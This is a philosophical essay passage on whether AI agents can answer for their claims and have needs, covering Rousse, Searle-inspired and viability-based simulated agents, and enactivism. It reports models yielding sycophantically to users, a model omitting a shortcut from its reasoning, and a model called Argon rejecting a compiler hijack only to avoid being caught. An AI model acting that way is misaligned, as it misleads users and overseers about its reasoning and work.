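In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse asks for more than meaningful words, and distinguishes having experiences from being able to make up one's mind and answer for the result. A cat that hears a tin opener anticipates food and may well have experiences, but it can't ask itself whether the sound is good evidence of food. A person who judges that a food truck is closed has taken a position. She ought to withdraw it if the window opens again, and she can explain it if a friend asks why she thought so.

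According to Rousse, this ability requires a speaker to follow the norms of her practice, commit herself to claims about how things are, and keep those commitments over time. She has to notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, and revise them because they are wrong. She also has to be able to explain all this to others. Drawing on Anscombe, he applies a similar idea to action. A person who says "I'm going to lose my temper" may be predicting her own behavior as an observer might, whereas a promise obliges her to make what she says true.

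He argues that current language models clearly fail this test. When a user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason, a model often gives way at once. It may write "You are right, I was mistaken", but Rousse thinks it is producing a reply that suits the conversation rather than withdrawing a claim it held. Training encourages this by rewarding replies that people like. Models also normally retain nothing from one conversation to the next. In a shorter version of the argument, *AI, Consciousness, and Moral Disorientation*, he adds that thousands of copies of a model may run at once with different histories, and that engineers can routinely train away its apparent commitments, which makes it hard to say who would answer for those commitments.

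Some of this describes how companies happen to build and train models. Training could reduce a model's tendency to yield too easily, and people who yield to a confident employer still have beliefs. Agents can also keep their claims and plans in a file that outlasts a conversation and check new requests against it. Rousse accepts that engineers are working on lasting records, conflict detection and learning during use, but he thinks a system would also need to be motivated to get things right for its own sake. Otherwise, it might settle a conflict in whichever direction was easier.

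His deeper point is that a person revises a claim because the evidence shows it to be false, while a program changes its output because its input has changed. The best reply is that both descriptions can be true of the same event. When a person changes her mind for a good reason, something in her brain also causes the change. A pattern across many cases distinguishes the good reason. She gives way to evidence but not to mere insistence, even when doing so is inconvenient, and then corrects whatever else she had based on the mistake. Researchers could look for the same pattern in an agent by challenging a correct plan with a bare denial, challenging a faulty one with evidence, and checking whether the agent's later actions follow the corrected plan.

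An agent that passed would answer for its plans in a practical sense. Rousse might still say that it didn't care whether it was right. But he reports that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have speculated that a system could have this kind of competence without any experience. He calls such a system a moral anomaly, since it could have responsibilities even though no one could wrong it. So his test is best understood as a test of agency, and passing it would leave open whether the agent has experience.

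The Google run shows why a complete log is not enough to pass. Answering for an action includes giving an account of it, and a model that leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning has given a misleading account. But even a complete account may give the wrong sort of reason. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler, a program that translates code, and writes that it must not because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That is a reason to avoid being caught, but answering for an action also requires being able to say what would be wrong with it if nobody found out.

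## Two simulated agents: one with explicit intentions, one with a bodily need

Rousse wanted a system to be motivated to get things right for its own sake, but it is hard to say what that would involve in a machine. Two small simulations help, because each contains something the other lacks. One agent, which paints cubes, has separate internal states for what it wants, what it plans and what it is doing, but it has nothing to lose if a cube turns out the wrong colour. The other has a number representing the condition of its body and learns to keep that number high, but it never plans or finishes anything.

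### Searle's analysis of intention

In *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, Tekülve and Schöner (2024) organised the painting agent around ideas from the American philosopher John Searle. Searle held that mental states differ in their *direction of fit*, much as the lists of Anscombe's detective and shopper do. Someone with a false belief should change the belief to fit the world, whereas someone with an unfulfilled intention should change the world to fit the intention. Searle used the term *condition of satisfaction* for what must be true for a mental state to succeed.

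Tekülve and Schöner use six kinds of state. Perception, memory and belief have to fit the world, while the world has to fit desires, prior intentions and intentions-in-action. The baker's decision on Thursday is a *prior intention*, and the intention she has in kneading the dough is an *intention-in-action*. Searle pointed out that people often have only an intention-in-action, as when someone gets up and paces without having decided to. He also made the agent's own action part of an intention's condition of satisfaction. If a friend bakes the loaf, the baker has the bread she wanted but hasn't carried out her intention.

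### An intention that switches itself off

In the painting agent, an intention is a pattern of activity that can keep itself going. The agent has many simulated neural fields, each covering a range of possibilities such as colours or positions. The activity u at each point x of a field changes as follows:

τ du(x)/dt = −u(x) + h + s(x) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′)) dx′

Here τ sets the speed of change. Without input, activity settles at a negative resting level, h. Input s, from the senses or other fields, raises it. Once activity at any point passes a threshold, the last term takes effect, and active points excite their neighbours and inhibit points further away. This produces a peak of activity, for instance over "yellow" in a colour field.

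A single unit can show how a peak outlasts its cause. Suppose its resting level is −5, its threshold is 0, and it adds 6 to its own activity whenever it is above the threshold. An input of 3 leaves it at −2, so it stays off. An input of 6 brings it to 1, so it switches on and climbs to 7. If the input then disappears, the unit falls only to 1 and stays on. An opposing signal of −4 would switch it off.

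In the agent, the opposing signal comes from success. Each intention sends another field a prediction of what the agent will perceive when the action is complete. While the agent drives to a paint bucket, for example, this field holds the target position. When the vehicle stops there, the predicted and perceived positions match, and a peak forms that switches the intention off. The peak then loses its support and fades. If the agent perceives a mismatch, or no match occurs in time, a *condition of dissatisfaction* ends the intention instead.

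Unlike the door agent in active inference, the painting agent has an active intention that suppresses competing intentions and resists distraction until something ends it.

### Finding yellow paint

The agent is a simulated vehicle with a camera and an arm. It is surrounded by small cubes that serve as canvases and taller blocks that serve as buckets of paint. Fixed but arbitrary rules determine what colour results when the agent puts a given paint on a given canvas. The agent learns these rules by painting canvases and seeing the results. In earlier work, Tekülve and Schöner showed that it could learn a rule from a single experience. Each rule becomes a "belief" that links the colours of the paint, the canvas and the result.

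In the main demonstration, the agent wants a canvas of a certain colour. This desire activates the belief that producing that colour requires yellow paint. The agent remembers several objects, but only one is both yellow and tall, as a yellow bucket would be. A "precondition" unit blocks the intention to drive until the agent has recalled where that bucket is. Another blocks the intention to apply paint until the agent has collected some.

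The agent collects the paint and then tries to recall a canvas of the right colour. It remembers none, so it starts exploring. It finds an object of the right colour but rejects it because it is a bucket, then continues exploring until it finds a suitable cube and paints it. The intention to paint stays active throughout the search and ends only when the cube has the desired colour.

Each step depends on the larger act, since a different desired colour would activate a different belief and might send the agent to a different bucket. The agent also responds to failure by trying something else, as the baker does when her dough stays flat. Its commitment is otherwise untested, because it never has to turn down a conflicting project and its prior intentions, which Tekülve and Schöner call somewhat rudimentary, cover a sequence lasting well under a day.

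The agent only partly meets Searle's requirement that it bring about the result itself. If someone pushed the vehicle to the bucket, the intention to drive there would presumably end just as if the agent had driven. Painting comes closer to Searle's account, because the system detects whether the colour changes while it is spraying.

The agent's desire is the simplest part of the design. It is a fixed value on a scale of hues, whereas a preference in active inference is a probability. Tekülve and Schöner describe the agent's goals as "entirely trivial and static". The agent has no reason to want purple, and it isn't harmed if a cube stays blue.

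### A slow state called perspective

Hongju Pae built the other agent in three stages. In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026), it had no body to maintain. Pae was interested in *perspective*, the way the same half-filled glass can strike one person as enough and another as too little. Pae represented the agent's perspective as a set of twelve numbers, g, that changes slowly as the agent gains experience. These numbers influence what the agent does, but Pae kept the training of its actions from changing them directly.

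The agent moved around a grid with three zones, which differed only in how noisy its observations were. It received no reward and learned by predicting its next observation. After 200 episodes it spent nearly all its time in the quietest zone. Pae then swapped the noise levels of the two outer zones back and forth, usually every 40 steps. The slow state adjusted gradually, and Pae describes its path as different for each direction of change. The randomness of the agent's choices differed little between directions. Pae calls the slow state's dependence on direction hysteresis and proposes it as a measurable sign of "perspective-like subjectivity".

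This is weak evidence for anything like subjectivity. Magnets show hysteresis too, so Grush's objection to finding Husserlian retention in every physical system applies here. Some of the difference also comes from the measure itself, which tracks how far g has moved along a line from its average under one noise pattern to its average under the other. Any slow variable that follows the noise will rise on this measure after one switch and fall after the reverse. Only a difference in the shape of the two curves would indicate hysteresis. Pae gives no figure for that difference and reports results from just five runs.

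In *Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026), the slow state also changed how the agent processed what it observed, so identical observations produced different internal codes depending on the agent's history. Five of the 16 values that control this adjustment shifted in a consistent direction across 30 runs, while the agent's behaviour stayed much the same.

### Adding a body

Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, then gave the agent an internal variable, u, for its bodily *viability*. The new grid has 15 rows and 15 columns. Observations become less noisy towards the right, and conditions for the body improve towards the top. At each step, viability changes according to

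uₜ₊₁ = 0.995uₜ − 0.002 − 0.001m + 0.05A

where m is 1 if the agent moves and 0 if it stays put, and A runs from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. An agent that starts at zero and rests in the top row gains 0.023 in one step, while one that rests in the bottom row loses 0.027. The agent doesn't sense u itself. It senses a version squeezed between 0 and 1, along with a noisy indication of whether neighbouring squares are better or worse.

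Part of the network learns to forecast how viability would change if the agent repeated each possible action for several steps. These forecasts don't affect the agent's actions on their own, so Pae adds a link called *conation*, which turns them into a preference for each action and trains the agent's choices to match. To see what each link contributes, Pae removed either this one or the one through which errors in predicting the body affect the slow state, and ran each version 30 times.

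| Version | Time in the top-right zone | Time at the bottom | Shift in the slow state after a bodily shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| Without conation | 38.4% | 14.6% | 0.19 |
| Without the link from body to slow state | 70.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 |

The top-right zone, where observations are clear and the body does well, covers a ninth of the grid. All three versions learned to forecast accurately, but the agents without conation used their forecasts much less. Their figure for this zone, 38.4 per cent, is still well above chance, probably because the right-hand side is easier to predict.

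For the last column, Pae lowered the trained agents' viability for 20 steps and then measured the slow state. In agents whose bodies could affect that state, the shock left a trace, and they went on processing identical inputs differently. Agents without that link showed little trace but maintained their bodies just as well, so the behaviour did not require the bodily "perspective".

Pae calls the agent reward-free and denies that the forecast is a substitute for reward, since agents can learn it without acting on it. That is true of the forecast but less convincing once conation is added, because Pae decided that training should favour actions that raise viability. Reversing that preference would produce an agent that sought out the bottom of the grid. The simulation also supplies the correct answers for the forecast by calculating what each repeated action would do to u, which animals have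 to learn without being given the answers.

This agent anticipates its bodily future and acts on what it anticipates, but it has no intention in Searle's sense. It doesn't set out to reach the top row and then treat the task as finished. In one respect, this design suits a bodily need better than the painting agent's would, because a living thing has to keep eating to stay alive.

### Does feeling come before time?

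Pae added the body last, to an agent that already carried its past forward and predicted what came next. Phenomenologists disagree about whether experience could have that order. Husserl took the consciousness of time to be the most basic structure of experience. He used *affection* for the pull that something exerts on a person's attention. If someone is talking to a friend in a café and the background music strikes a harsh note, the music suddenly stands out to her, including the phrases just past, and she is drawn to listen to what follows. Husserl concluded that affection already has a structure in time.

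Francisco Varela and Natalie Depraz reversed the order. They held that anticipation always involves feeling, as when a writer is irritated because the right word won't come, and that such feelings depend on processes in the brain and body that give rise to the flow of experience. In *What could come before time?*, Bogotá (2024) replies that these processes take time. If this is clock time, the argument doesn't establish whether feeling or time comes first in experience. If it is experienced time, then feeling presupposes the experienced time it was meant to produce.

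Bogotá therefore rejects the claim that feeling comes before time, and argues instead that each depends on the other. A pull on someone's attention draws her towards something she could do next, so there is no affection without protention. And if nothing affected her, she would have nothing from which to form anticipations. He points out that in severe depression the future seems closed and things lose their appeal, and that trauma can leave people with a sense that their future has been cut short. These cases make it plausible that feeling and anticipation change together, but they don't show that neither could exist alone, as his view requires.

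In Pae's agent, the slow state and the bodily signal can be separated. The earlier versions had a slow state and predictions but no bodily signal, and in the final version Pae could cut the link between body and slow state without disturbing the agent's movements. If Bogotá is right about experience, the slow state and the viability signal do not yet model what he describes. The bodily forecast comes closer, at least when conation is switched on, because the same quantity then both concerns the future and draws the agent towards an action.

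### The argument from precarious life

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think no such signal could be enough, because a future can matter only to a being that can stop existing. This argument comes from *enactivism*, which holds that the mind grows out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. A bacterium must take in sugar and rebuild its parts or it will fall apart. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whatever an observer thinks, whereas the right setting for a thermostat depends on what its owner wants. Heidegger said that things matter to a person because her own existence is an issue for her, and enactivists find a simple form of this in every organism.

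Froese (2017), in *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious*, treats mortality as part of what makes meaning possible, and accepts that this won't satisfy anyone looking for a functionalist solution. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that engineers should stop giving agents goals and instead create conditions in which an agent has to produce and sustain itself. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss a version that requires less than a living body, in which self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, somewhat like habits, might give an artificial agent values of its own.

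The most detailed recent theory of this kind, set out in *A Matter of Time*, explains why time matters. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) start from the fact that the parts of an organism wear out at different rates. An enzyme may act in a fraction of a second and last for days, but the cell has to replace it before it fails. They call a system *autonomous* if it regenerates the structures it needs to function, and *goal-directed* if it also tends towards conditions that keep it going. *Agency* also requires anticipation. The system must adjust how it interacts with its surroundings according to what may happen, using an organisation that it produces and maintains itself.

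The theory doesn't require living tissue. López-Díaz and Gershenson say a language model on its own is not an agent, because it does not maintain its hardware, power supply or standards of success, but they allow that it could be part of a larger system that did. They propose testing for autonomy by disrupting a structure and seeing whether the system restores it. To test for anticipation, they propose checking whether the system's internal states help predict its future viability, and whether disturbing those states makes it worse at staying viable. These two checks resemble the probes and interventions that researchers used on the Sokoban player.

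Pae's agent might do well on the anticipation test because it forecasts its viability and acts on the forecast. Both agents would fail the autonomy test. For example, if someone deleted the unit that holds the intention to paint, no other part of the program would rebuild it.

Being able to perish isn't enough to give something a stake in the future. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting more wax, and it can go out, but nothing matters to it. López-Díaz and Gershenson exclude flames because a flame doesn't produce and repair the structures that sustain it. That is a reasonable distinction, but it makes the argument depend on self-production rather than mortality.

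It is also doubtful that a being must be able to perish to have concerns. If the baker learned that she could never die, a lunch without bread would still disappoint her. An enactivist can reply that she acquired her concerns as a mortal creature and has kept them. That may be true, but it explains only how concerns first arise and leaves open whether a being could acquire them in some other way.

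### Is a simulated need a need?

A functionalist holds that something is a need because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The baker's hunger registers a shortage, directs her attention to food and eases when she eats. If a variable in a program did all this, the functionalist would count it as a need. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) similarly explains what an event means to a software agent by how it bears on the agent's goals, without appealing to life.

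*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) objects that an algorithm's goals always come from outside it, whereas the first goal of any organism is to go on existing. The functionalist can answer that the baker didn't choose to get hungry either. Evolution gave her hunger, much as Pae gave the agent its viability signal. But hunger helps to keep the baker alive, while the viability signal doesn't help to keep the program running. By Pae's equation, the viability of an agent that stayed in the bottom row for ever would level off at about −5.4. Pae describes no point at which the agent would die or even slow down, so it could go on acting at that level just as it had at its highest.

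Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of a mind would understand anything. He would have said the same of the painting agent, although its designers took their terms from him. The usual reply is that some things survive simulation. A simulated calculator really does add, and a program that plays chess against a simulated opponent is really playing chess. Intention in Bratman's sense seems to belong with adding and chess, because it consists in how a state guides planning and action. So the painting agent can have a simple form of intention without having anything at stake. Need seems more like rain, because to need something is to be worse off without it, and a falling number doesn't by itself make anything worse off.

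A designer could add a rule to Pae's program that erases the agent when its viability drops below −3, but the agent would then cease to exist only because someone had written that rule. A real robot with a battery is a better case, because its motors stop when the charge runs out, without any such rule. A functionalist might say that depending on power to keep working is all it takes to have a need. An enactivist would answer that the robot's parts survive the loss of power, that the robot did not make them, and that the loss matters only to whoever wanted it to work. The battery doesn't settle this disagreement, but it could bring a need into conflict with an intention, which neither simulation tests. A painting robot with a falling charge and a half-painted cube would have to choose between finishing the cube and recharging.
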